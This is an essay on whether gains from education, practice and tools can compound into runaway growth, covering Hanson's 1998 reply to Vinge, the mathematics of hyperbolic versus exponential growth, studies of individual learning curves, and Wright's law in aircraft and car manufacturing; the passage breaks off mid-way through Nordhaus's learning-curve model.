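# Whether Gains from Education and Cognitive Tools Can Compound, and Why Learning Follows Power Laws

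## Hanson's argument and the shapes of growth

People extend their mental abilities by going to school, practising, copying better methods from one another, and building tools, from written numerals to computers, that take over part of the work. Economists count the resulting skills and knowledge as human capital because they raise what a person can produce. Some of these gains seem as if they should compound. Someone who has become better at solving problems can use that skill to find ways to improve further, and an engineer with a faster computer can use it to design the next one. Why, then, have these gains not led to runaway growth?

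Runaway growth, in this sense, is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising because each gain speeds up the next. An economy that expands by 3 percent a year for two centuries ends up about 370 times as large, but its growth is not runaway because the rate never rises. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson responded to a prediction that superhuman intelligence would soon set off explosive growth. He argued that education, practice and tools have not produced runaway growth because the easy gains come first and later ones are harder to get.

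### Why Good and Vinge expected an explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that this conclusion depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. The first machine has to build a second and the second a third, and each has to be better than the last at building machines as well as at everything else.

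The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge extended the argument to people. In *The Singularity* (1993), he named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers might reach it by themselves, large networks might reach it together with their users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain directly. People remain part of the system in all but the first. Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification." The broader term "intelligence augmentation" covers any way of raising what people can do mentally, through tools, training or biology, while they remain part of the work. Vinge thought amplification was very likely easier than pure AI because the hardest design problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that even in 1993, a person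 with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge based his expectation of rapid progress on an analogy with natural selection, which tests changes in the real world, one generation at a time. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations faster still to bring a similar jump. He saw no reason why progress would not then produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

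### Hanson's reply

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week open discussion followed on an email list. Hanson's own comment began by reconstructing the assumptions needed to believe in an intelligence explosion. The first is that intelligence multiplies productivity, so a smarter engineer does any mental task in less time. The others are that one of her tasks is to make herself 1 percent smarter, and that this task stays equally hard however smart she gets. If all three hold, her intelligence reaches infinity within a finite time.

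Hanson disputed the last assumption. Anyone who starts with the easiest improvements will find the remaining ones harder, and he gave four cases where he thought this had happened.

Students learn things and also learn how to learn, so schooling has the self-reinforcing element that the argument depends on. But schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and further schooling eventually adds less to productivity.

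Factory workers get faster with experience, but their improvement slows along a power law, a relation in which each doubling of one quantity multiplies another by the same factor. A worker who needs 100 minutes for the first unit and 80 for the second would need 64 for the fourth and about 51 for the eighth. To cut the time by another fifth, the worker has to double the total number of units made.

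Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. Hanson attributed it to better ways of thinking and teaching. If better thinking led to still better ways of thinking, the rise might have accelerated, but by his account it stayed steady.

His last case was engineering, where computers and communication aids had for decades made engineers "smarter" in effect without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Design problems got harder as the engineers improved.

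Hanson gave no figures for any of the four, and some test Vinge's claim better than others. A worker who assembles parts faster does not get better at discovering faster ways to assemble them, so the factory curve mostly describes improvement with little feedback. The IQ case has some feedback, since one generation's better thinkers teach the next, but the link is loose, and whether a rise in test scores counts as "steady" depends on the scale of the test. Chip design comes closest to what Good and Vinge described, because each generation of chips is used to design the next. A constant doubling time there, despite ever better tools, is a problem for anyone who expects this feedback to accelerate progress.

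### Four shapes that growth can take

The four cases do not all have the same shape, and the disagreement with Vinge is partly about shape. In exponential growth, a quantity grows by a constant percentage in each unit of time. Exponential approach to a limit is nearly the opposite, despite the similar name. Each trial closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap to a fixed ceiling, so the gains shrink towards zero. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level reached, and the equation gives an infinite value at a finite date.

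The table shows the output of four imaginary workers who all start at 1. The first worker's output follows a power law, rising by 25 percent each time the number of periods doubles. The second's grows by 10 percent per period. The third's closes 30 percent of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 2 each period. The fourth's growth rate starts at 7 percent per period and rises in proportion to output, so it doubles when output doubles.

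| Period | Power law | Exponential growth | Exponential approach to a limit | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 2.85 | 1.98 | 4.67 |
| 14 | 2.34 | 3.45 | 1.99 | 14.00 |
| 16 | 2.44 | 4.18 | 2.00 | no value (infinite at period 15) |

At period 8, all four workers have roughly doubled their output. Someone who knew only their output at the start and at period 8 could not tell them apart, though their later output will differ enormously. The order of the gains is more informative. The biggest gains come at the start under the power law and the approach to a limit, while the early gains under hyperbolic growth are among the smallest.

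No physical quantity becomes infinite, and the people who use hyperbolic models generally know this. Vinge wrote in his responses to the commentators that he did not mean anything would. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, argues that such a model can still fit current or near-future growth well, even though some factor outside the equation must take over before the critical date. Even this weaker claim is demanding. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of routes to superhuman AI, counts sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption and notes that frictions arise in finite natural systems. Ord describes a narrow family of curves that also outgrow every exponential but do not reach infinity at a finite date, so evidence of acceleration would not by itself be evidence of hyperbolic growth.

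### The engineer who makes herself 1 percent smarter

A numerical version of Hanson's engineer example shows how much depends on the assumption he attacked. Suppose her first step takes a month, and each step lets her do every mental task, including the next step, 1 percent faster.

If the task stays equally hard, the second step takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third takes 1/1.01² of a month, and so on. These times form a geometric series, and infinitely many of them add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.01), or 101 months. Her ability after t months is close to 101/(101 − t) times its starting value, which is a hyperbola. It doubles after about 51 months, again about 25 months later, and again about 13 months after that. It reaches 100 times its starting value about one month before the 101 months are up.

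If each step is 1 percent harder than the one before, the added difficulty exactly cancels the added ability, and every step takes one month. Her ability then grows exponentially at 1 percent a month, doubling about every 70 months for as long as the pattern holds.

If each step is 2 percent harder than the last, it takes about 1 percent longer. Her ability then rises in nearly a straight line, by about 1 percent of its original level each month. If each step is 3 percent harder, her ability in the long run grows roughly as the square root of the time elapsed, which is a power law.

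The engineer becomes smarter without limit in all of these cases, and any given problem takes her less time than it used to. So we can't tell whether growth runs away just from knowing that people can use their intelligence to raise their intelligence. Hanson is right about that, and it is the most solid part of his reply.

The same arithmetic also weakens part of Hanson's argument, because rising difficulty alone does not prevent an explosion. If each step is half a percent harder than the last, infinitely many steps still take a finite time, 202 months instead of 101. At 0.9 percent, they take 1,010 months, or about 84 years. Growth is explosive whenever difficulty rises more slowly than ability, and examples in which later gains are harder do not show which of the two rises faster. Economists who model AI research derive a condition of the same form. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the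 Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the growth rate keeps increasing only if the returns to research, adjusted for ideas getting harder to find, exceed 1.

How long each step takes also matters. Once the engineer is 30 times as able as at the start, a step of constant difficulty takes her about a day. If part of the step can't be done any faster, such as an experiment that has to run overnight, the steps stop getting shorter and her ability grows exponentially, at 1 percent a day. That is still very fast, but her ability never becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord defines generation time as the time a feedback loop takes to get from one improvement to the next one it makes possible. He shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

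In the 1998 discussion, the commentator Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a version of the engineer's argument with computers in her place. He supposed that human-equivalent computers take two years to double computer speeds. The faster computers then need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He objected that the model ties the pace of hardware progress to the amount of thinking put into it. He believed that over the previous half century the pace had not increased in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research, but he didn't have the data and asked the list whether anyone did.

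### One-time jumps and faster growth

In his comment, Hanson separately argued that even if people become smarter or think faster, and so complete certain calculations in less time, the cost of some kinds of production falls only once and world output jumps only once. Economists call this one-time rise a level effect, and they call a lasting rise in the growth rate a growth effect. In an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, a level effect of 10 percent leaves output 10 percent above its old path for good. A growth effect that raises the rate from 3 to 3.3 percent adds less at first, but it overtakes the level effect after about 33 years, and the gap keeps widening.

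A long series of level effects can amount to growth. The engineer gets only 1 percent jumps, and whether the resulting growth is linear or explosive depends on their spacing. But Hanson denied that a single improvement in intelligence, even a large one, implies permanently faster growth.

The size of the jump is also in question. In a companion paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson observed that most production needs many inputs, so a dramatic gain in one of them usually does little for the final product. If generating electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay for transporting it, which makes up most of the price. He argued that to produce explosive growth, a technology would have to raise the return on even the worst investment that people still make, so it would have to improve almost every form of capital. Intelligence is a better candidate than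 electricity. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson noted that wages make up about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so anything that replaced or dramatically improved human labour "would be a very big deal".

Hanson also conceded that there is reason to suspect that growth rates increase with the size of the world economy, because more people with more resources try out more ideas. An improvement in intelligence could therefore raise the growth rate by enlarging the economy. The estimates in his companion paper fit this pattern. Growth in consumption per head rose from about zero in 1750 to 0.8 percent a year in 1825, 1.3 percent in 1905 and 2 percent in 1995, though the first figure comes from only two countries and he warned that it was very crude. But he argued that this kind of loop must have been running for millennia, so it is a reason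 to expect only that the historical acceleration will continue. He thought that continued acceleration might bring very fast growth in roughly a century and a half.

With that concession, Hanson no longer denies that gains can compound. His 2008 article described two opposing effects: easy ideas run out, but a larger economy can afford a wider search for new ones. He treated which effect is stronger as an empirical question for each era. In the estimates he used, world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Yet he found little sign of acceleration between 1950 and 2003, despite enormous technical change.

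### Vinge's answer

Vinge's written response to Hanson dealt mainly with whether humans could understand superhuman minds, and hardly with the exhaustion of easy gains. Hanson pressed him on this in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), writing that the central issue was now timing. Most people, he wrote, would accept that superhuman intelligence may transform the world within a billion years, but Vinge thought it likely within decades, with the transformation itself taking a few years. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and raised two objections. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years in which the processors, human brains, did not get faster, and computer processors had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Yudkowsky's argument already contained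 the obvious reply to the second objection, which is that computers then did a negligible share of the world's thinking, so speeding them up could not yet noticeably increase the total.

Vinge returned to augmentation on 16 September in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998). He agreed that it might develop slowly, but added that once it happened it might be explosive. He thought it could also arrive unnoticed, out of research that seemed irrelevant to the public. He guessed that two other futures were likelier: a very abrupt takeoff in networks of many small devices, and one where nothing happens because people never learn to manage complex software. For the second, he had earlier made up "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the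 same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would yield only linear progress in what they can do. Vinge offered this law only as a possibility, but it is a simple version of Hanson's argument.

Vinge's reply is coherent, because hyperbolic growth looks slow and then explosive to people living through it. But he gave no mechanism for it, and it could be true in two different ways. The loop may already be running, with each round a little shorter than the last. The shortening should then show in the data early, since the constant-difficulty engineer finishes her steps in half the original time once she has doubled her ability. A constant doubling time for chips or a steady rise in IQ is evidence against this version. Alternatively, the loop may start only when the tools pass some threshold, in which case records from before the threshold are weak evidence in either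 direction. Hanson did not claim to have ruled this out. He later explained in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* that he had never said a singularity would not happen, only that its proponents had not made clear what it was or offered a coherent argument for it.

### What has to be measured

The dispute depends on quantities that people can, in principle, measure. One is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much an improvement raises the ability to find further improvements, as distinct from the ability to do the job at hand. Another is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the engineer's case, both were percentages, and the outcome depended on which was larger.

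Neither can be inferred from a growth curve without knowing what went into it. If output grows at a steady rate while the number of researchers doubles every decade, each researcher is contributing less to that rate. The time per round has to be measured separately, including the parts that cleverness can't shorten. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, applies the same requirements to claims about machines and warns that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. It also adds a requirement of transfer, meaning improvement on one task from practice on another. Getting better at chess can help a student with learning in general only if the student also gets better at something besides chess.

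Hanson's examples are mostly evidence about rising difficulty, and even on that point they are ambiguous. Progress may slow because the next step is hard, or because the last step didn't make anyone better at making further progress. A better tool or teaching method could remove the second obstacle without changing the first.

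## How practice speeds up one person's work

Hanson's factory worker gets faster by repeating the same job. Psychologists have studied this kind of improvement for about a century, using tasks short enough for people to repeat hundreds or thousands of times. Practice is also a fairly clean test of the claim that gains must shrink, because the task stays the same and so doesn't get harder. If the learner's improvement slows, either further improvements are harder to find or there is little left to improve.

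### What the experiments measure

In a typical experiment, a person performs a short task over and over, such as pressing a fixed sequence of keys or checking a sum. The experimenter records how long each attempt, or trial, takes. The usual formula for the result is

T = a + cN^(−b)

Here T is the time the person needs on trial number N. The constant a is the floor, the time the task would still take after unlimited practice. The constant c is the extra time above the floor on the first trial, so that trial takes a + c. The learning exponent b sets how quickly the extra time shrinks, so each doubling of N multiplies the extra time by 2^(−b).

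With no floor and b = 0.32, each doubling of practice reduces the time to 80 percent of what it was, which gives the earlier sequence of 100, 80, 64 and 51 minutes. With the same exponent and a floor of 40 minutes, the sequence would be 100, 88, 78 and 71, and no amount of practice would bring the time below 40. The power law of practice is the claim that people's times follow this formula.

Time is a fair measure only if the quality of the work stays the same, because people can go faster by accepting more mistakes. Time also doesn't capture much of what people practice for. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019) give the example, in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, of a violinist who has worked on a slow movement for years and does not want to finish it sooner.

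### From mirror tracing to a law

In 1926 the psychologist G. S. Snoddy had people trace a path they could see only in a mirror, and their error scores improved along a power law. The best-known evidence about how practice affects the time a task takes came in 1959 from the British psychologist Edward Crossman, who credited the relationship to a Dutch researcher named de Jong. Crossman plotted the logarithm of the time against the logarithm of the number of trials, which turns a power law with no minimum time into a straight line. He got good straight lines for sorting cards, adding digits, learning mazes and operating a lathe.

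His most famous data came from cigar making. Rosenbaum and Janczyk went back to his article and doctoral thesis and found that the data covered ten women with different amounts of experience operating cigar-making machines. Times were still falling very slightly even among those who had made more than ten million cigars.

This curve is weaker evidence for endless improvement than its fame suggests. It combines data from ten women at different points in their careers. If slow workers tended to leave the factory, the women who had made ten million cigars would be faster than the newcomers even if nobody had learned anything for years.

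Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom established the regularity as a law in a chapter of Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). Most researchers had associated it with skills that combine perception and movement, but Newell and Rosenbloom argued that it holds for practice of every kind. They wrote that a plot of log time against log trials "always yields a straight line, more or less". They examined 15 experiments, on tasks from simple movements to problem solving. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, report that a power law fitted all 15 data sets better than an exponential curve after Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each one over its participants. For two decades after the chapter appeared, psychologists judged theories of skill partly by whether they could reproduce the power law. Newell and Rosenbloom's own theory was that people learn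 to handle increasingly large chunks of a task as single units.

### One person's key presses

Evans and colleagues give the fitted constants for one participant in an experiment on complex sequences of key presses. With times in seconds, the power law for this person's median time is

T = 0.10 + 15.8 N^(−0.26)

Each doubling of experience removes about 16 percent of the time above the floor. By this formula, the person needs 4.9 seconds on trial 100, 4.1 on trial 200, 3.4 on trial 400 and 2.9 on trial 800. The savings shrink as Hanson described, with the second hundred trials saving 0.8 seconds and the four hundred trials from 400 to 800 saving less.

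But the same paper also fits an exponential approach to a limit to the same person's times:

T = 1.71 + 4.6 e^(−0.0022N)

In this version, the time falls toward a minimum of 1.71 seconds. Each trial reduces the remaining difference by about 0.22 percent, so the difference halves every 315 trials. The table gives the time in seconds under each formula.

| Trial | Power law | Exponential approach to a limit |
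|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 800 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 12,800 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The experiment ran for about 800 trials, so the last three rows are extrapolations. Between trials 100 and 800, the two formulas never differ by much more than half a second. Single trials vary by about that much, so it is hard to choose between the formulas in this range. The extremes are more informative, because there the power law gives nearly 16 seconds for the first trial and, after enough practice, a tenth of a second for a whole sequence of key presses. Evans and colleagues call both estimates implausible.

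### Individuals approach a limit

In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort tested the power law on individuals in *The Power Law Repealed*. They fitted 7,910 learning series from 475 people separately instead of averaging them first, and an exponential approach to a limit fitted most of the series better than a power law did. They argued that averaging had produced the earlier result. When people learn at different rates, everyone contributes to the improvement early on, but later only the slow learners do, so the average has a longer tail than any individual curve.

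*Snoddy (1926) revisited* (Stratton, Liu and colleagues, 2007) found the same result with Snoddy's own task, mirror tracing. An exponential curve fitted the individuals' data best, while a power law fitted the averaged data better. The 16 adults in the study practised on five consecutive days, then again a week later and a month later.

Larger data sets don't help identify the shape of individual learning curves if they pool the learners. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (Wei, Wang and Dong, 2026) analysed 2.46 million notes that 1,074 learners in Chinese schools had sung to an automatic assessment program. The share of correct notes rose from 65.6 percent on the first attempt at a pitch to 72.7 percent by the thirtieth. Accuracy clearly improved with practice, but individual learners could have been following power laws, following exponential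 curves or improving in sudden jumps.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort were not sure that their own method had been fair to the power law, and with Evans they tested it again. One worry was that the exponential formula might bend into more shapes and so fit better by luck. To guard against this, they scored each formula by an estimate of how well it would predict observations left out of the fit. The other worry was that some people improve slowly at first and speed up later. A power law starts with its steepest drop, so a slow start counts against it even if the rest of the curve fits. Evans and colleagues therefore added a delay to both formulas. The delayed exponential is

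T = a + c(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN))

where r is the rate of learning and τ sets the delay. At τ = 0 this is the ordinary exponential approach. As τ grows, a slow opening stage appears, and the curve becomes slow, then fast, then slow again.

They compared four formulas on 17 data sets from the earlier study. The delayed exponential did best in 11 and the ordinary exponential in four, including the one that contains the key-press learner. The delayed power law did best in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, though its lead in one was negligible. The ordinary power law never did best. The case against a simple power law is therefore strong for short, well-defined skills, but the result can't be applied directly to a career in engineering, because these were laboratory tasks with between 4 and 36 participants each.

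This is worse for compounding than a power law would be. Suppose a worker follows an 80 percent curve with no floor. She doubles her speed whenever her total number of trials grows about 8.7-fold. Because the later trials are shorter, her total working time has to grow only about 4.4-fold. She gets more practice per hour as she gets faster, and although this feedback is too weak to stop her progress from slowing, she keeps improving indefinitely.

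When response time falls exponentially toward a floor, the total possible improvement is limited. The key-press learner can go from 6.3 seconds to 1.71, or 3.7 times as fast, and she has closed 99 percent of that gap after about 2,100 trials. Fitting more trials into an hour only brings her to the floor sooner. Each gain uses up part of a fixed amount of improvement instead of making further gains possible. A power law with a floor above zero also has a limit, but approaches it far more slowly.

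The two curves also differ in why progress slows. Under the exponential curve, each trial achieves the same fraction of the remaining possible improvement. If the exponential curve is right, people learn as well on trial 800 as on trial 8, and their progress slows because they have less left to gain. Under the power law with a floor, the fraction itself shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trials.

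In *The Curve of Learning With and Without Instructions*, van Maanen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assumed that learning follows an exponential curve and tested whether teaching can change its limit. A hundred students learned which of two keys to press for each picture in a set. In half of the blocks, the experimenters showed them the right keys first, and in the other half, the students had to learn them from feedback. Instructions made the students faster at the start when they had to learn 8 or 16 pictures at once, but had no clear effect on the rate of learning and did not improve the final speed. The head start therefore faded with practice, so it was less than a level effect, which would have lasted. But pressing one of two keys leaves almost no room for a better method, so this experiment could hardly have detected the kind of teaching that improves final speed.

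### When people change their method

The floor depends on how a person does the task. In one of the laboratory tasks, alphabet arithmetic, people check statements such as "F + 9 = O". A beginner counts nine letters on from F. After enough repetitions she remembers that the statement is true, which is faster than counting could ever become with practice.

Evans and colleagues also analysed alphabet-arithmetic data that the psychologist Timothy Rickard published in 2004, in which 71 percent of the practice series contain a sharp transition of this kind. The delayed exponential again did better than the other formulas, but they concluded that it did not describe the data adequately. In about half of all the series, people who had become fast sometimes slipped back into slow responses, which no smooth curve can fit.

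Studies of telegraph operators in the 1890s showed that learners can get stuck on a plateau and then start improving again. Evans and colleagues note that plateaus tend to disappear when experimenters let people rest and teach them the best method at the start. This is good experimental practice, but it means many of the smooth curves in this literature come from people who had no better method left to find.

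*Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) is the largest study of what happens otherwise. It used data from four games on Lumosity, an online brain-training program sold by Lumos Labs, where Hardy worked. In the first game, players decide whether a symbol matches the one just before it, and in the second, whether it matches the one two before it. In the third, they say which way the middle bird of a flock is pointing, and in the fourth, they find words that begin with three given letters. The score is the number of correct answers or words within a time limit. Donner and Hardy analysed the first 500 scores of everyone who had completed a game at least 500 times, which gave 25,280 curves from 22,460 people.

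Averaged over players, the scores for each game followed a single power law with an R² above 0.99, but individual players' curves followed one less closely. Donner and Hardy's program fitted a separate power law to every stretch of 50 or more consecutive sessions, then looked for the breakpoints that minimized the total error plus a penalty for each extra piece. Most often it split a player's curve into two or three pieces. After Donner and Hardy subtracted the estimated measurement noise, a single power law explained 86 percent of the variation in the individual curves, and the split version explained 91 percent.

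At 78 percent of the breaks, the player's score dropped at first. But in more than 80 percent of cases, within 50 sessions the new curve had risen above the level the old one would have reached. Later gains also followed breaks without a drop. Donner and Hardy interpret the breaks as changes of strategy, in which the player gives up a well-practised method for one that is worse at first but better in the long run. When a player's curve had more than one piece, the first typically lasted about 125 sessions, or two to three months. Older players had fewer breaks, even after Donner and Hardy adjusted for their scores and overall improvement.

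The program's count of breaks for any one person is rough. When Donner and Hardy tried their method on simulated curves, it wrongly split about 18 percent of those that had only one piece, and it got the number of pieces wrong more than half the time. The evidence for the dip and recovery across thousands of players is stronger. To check that the fitting procedure had not created this pattern, they put the pieces in random order, measured the pattern again and subtracted the result.

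The cause of the breaks is less certain, because the data include scores but no observations of players' strategies. The paper considers whether several people shared an account and whether players had forgotten part of the skill. Forgetting could explain a dip, but not why players then did better than before. Switching from a mouse to a touchscreen might produce the same dip and recovery without any new strategy. People who play one game 500 times are also unusual. Those who gave their age averaged 51, and players who had stopped improving may have quit long before 500 games.

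Broken exponential curves explained 90.4 percent of the variation, and broken power laws with the same number of constants explained 90.6 percent, so the study doesn't establish which formula is better. Donner and Hardy also converted the scores to ranks and then to a bell curve, which changes the shape of a learning curve but can't turn a rise into a fall. For predicting how a person will improve, the breaks matter far more than the formula used between them.

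### Whether better methods can stop the slowdown

If people can change methods, the claim that learning must slow holds only for practice with one method. Longer-term progress depends on how often a worker finds a better method and how much it helps. Suppose each new method doubles her speed and takes 125 sessions to find. Her speed then grows exponentially, even though her progress with each method levels off. If each method instead took half as long to find as the one before, her growth would be hyperbolic.

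The Lumosity players did not show this pattern. Their later pieces had slightly higher limits than their earlier ones, but the players gained more slowly within them. Each piece lasted about as long as the one before, so there is no sign that finding one better method helped a player find the next. This is weak evidence against such feedback, because 500 sessions leave room for only a few long pieces and the program ignored any stretch shorter than 50 sessions.

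The averages are more informative here, even though they mislead about the shape of individual curves. The improvement in the average score from one session to the next is the average of all the players' improvements, including those that came from a change of method, and it kept shrinking. New strategies may have helped particular players, but on the scale Donner and Hardy used, their effects were too small or too rare to keep the group's improvement from slowing.

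In a game with one rule and a 45-second clock, a player may run out of good strategies after finding two or three, but many jobs offer more. Because of the dip, a worker who judges a new method by its first few results will usually go back to the old one. Donner and Hardy suggest that training programs could track each learner's curve and introduce the next strategy once the learner has mastered the current one. That would save some unnecessary practice, but someone would first have to know what the next strategy is.

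## How costs fall as factories gain experience

Factory costs usually fall along the same kind of curve as a single worker's times, with progress slowing even though a factory has more ways to improve its methods. Someone who practises alone has to find each better method alone, while a factory has engineers, managers and hundreds of workers who can look for improvements, and it can buy better machines.

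### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of aircraft against the number built. Each doubling of the total cut the labour needed per aircraft by the same fraction, and the needs for materials and overhead fell too. Wright's law extends this finding to the unit cost of other products:

C(X) = C₁X^(−b)

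Here X is experience, the running total of units produced. C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C(X) is the cost of unit number X, and b is the learning exponent. When experience doubles, unit cost falls to 2^(−b) times its previous value, and this fraction is called the progress ratio. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* reports that Wright's estimates led engineers to expect a saving of 20 percent per doubling, which is a progress ratio of 80 percent. Many writers quote the saving instead and call it the learning rate.

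The table follows an 80 percent curve for an imaginary factory that builds ten aircraft a month and spends $1 million on the first.

| Aircraft built | Cost of the latest one | Average cost so far | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 3 days |
| 10 | $477,000 | $632,000 | 1 month |
| 100 | $227,000 | $327,000 | 10 months |
| 1,000 | $108,000 | $159,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $52,000 | $76,000 | 83 years |

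The cost of each aircraft falls more over the first ten built than over the next 9,990. The slowdown is even greater when measured over time, because at a steady rate of output each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before. If output grows exponentially, cumulative output doubles at regular intervals and cost falls by a constant percentage a year. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that Wright's law and Moore's law are equivalent in that case.

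Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. The formula relates cost to output but does not show who or what has learned, or whether any learning has occurred.

Progress ratios vary widely between products. Benkard's figure for the first 112 of Lockheed's L-1011 airliners is 70 percent. For lithium-ion batteries, an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF, cited in Full Stack Economics' *Why battery costs have plunged 89 percent since 2010*, works out at about 82 percent. Data on 523 American military products from the Second World War, assembled by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, give about 93 percent. The ratio can also exceed 100 percent. Nuclear reactors have become more expensive as the world has built more of them, according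 to Atouife and Jenkins (2026) in *The structure of technological learning*, though costs in South Korea seem to have fallen with local experience.

These differences compound with each doubling of experience. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, a product with a ratio of 70 percent costs 3 percent of what it did at first. With a ratio of 80 percent, it costs 11 percent, and with a ratio of 90 percent, it costs 35 percent.

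### Inside a car plant

Most studies of Wright's law have data on little more than a plant's output and costs, so they can't show where the learning happens. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant over a production year, with data on several hundred operations per car. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and reorganized the workers into teams, so in many ways the plant was starting over. Its equipment then stayed essentially the same all year, so new machines can't explain the later gains.

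Levitt and colleagues counted defects instead of costs, because the speed of the line depended heavily on demand and holidays. The average car had about 70 defects during assembly in mid-August, about 20 eight weeks later, and about 10 by the end of the year. Cumulative output grew a hundredfold in those first eight weeks. The fitted learning exponent was about 0.3, so each tenfold rise in cumulative output halved the defect rate. Each doubling reduced it to 81 percent of its previous level, almost exactly Wright's figure for aircraft.

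The company also audited 15 to 20 finished cars a day, and these audits show a similar decline in defects, with the most serious faults disappearing fastest. The improvement therefore probably wasn't just the result of workers becoming less willing to report problems. Time alone doesn't explain it either, because once Levitt and colleagues allowed for cumulative output, defects rose slightly over time, if anything.

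The plant added a second shift seven weeks after the first. Its workers were new and had spent one week watching the first shift, but they had fewer defects than the first shift from the beginning, and their defect rate stayed about 5 to 10 percent lower on average. If the first shift's gains had consisted of personal skill, the newcomers should have started with a high defect rate and worked it down. The two shifts also tended to have trouble at the same stations, although different people worked there.

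Absences provide another test, because the plant loses the use of a worker's skill when that worker is away. Departments had more defects when more people were absent, but the effect was small. Levitt and colleagues calculated that keeping absences at the low level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1 percent. They concluded that most of the knowledge was in the plant's equipment and organization, for example in adjusted tools or redesigned workstations. They could not rule out that the first shift taught the second everything in a week, but that would not explain why the second shift did better than the first.

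This matters for compounding because a plant's knowledge outlasts the people who acquired it. A better-designed workstation helps everyone who uses it, while skill has to be built again in each new worker. But although the plant's stock of knowledge persisted, it grew more and more slowly. There is also little sign that the plant became better at improving. A defect on one car tended to cause further defects on at least the next 15 cars, probably because workers lost time or concentration while dealing with it. Better troubleshooting should have reduced this knock-on effect, but the effect was as large at the end of the year as at the start.

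A fifth of the stations caused more than 80 percent of the defects, but the better and worse stations improved by similar percentages. So running out of bad stations to fix does not by itself explain why the plant's progress slowed.

### Cause and effect

A straight line on logarithmic axes does not prove that making more of something lowers its cost. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, imagines solar panels whose cost falls by 20 percent every two years for reasons unrelated to production. If cumulative output also happens to double every two years, the data will lie exactly on an 80 percent curve. A government that paid for extra panels to move down the curve faster would not make the cost fall any faster.

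Falling costs can also raise output, because customers buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. This can happen even if producing more does not reduce costs.

The economist William Nordhaus put both problems into a small model. In Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, he warned against the growing use of learning curves in energy and climate models. As Lafond and colleagues set the model out, unit cost c depends on experience and on time t:

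c = c₀X^(−b)e^(−at)

Here c₀ is a constant, b is the true learning exponent, and a is the rate at which cost falls for outside reasons, such as better materials from another industry. Demand would grow at rate d if the price stayed the same, and it rises by ε percent for each 1 percent cut in price. Price equals cost, and everything grows exponentially. Someone who then fits Wright's law to the data without allowing for time will find

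measured exponent = (a + bd)/(aε + d)

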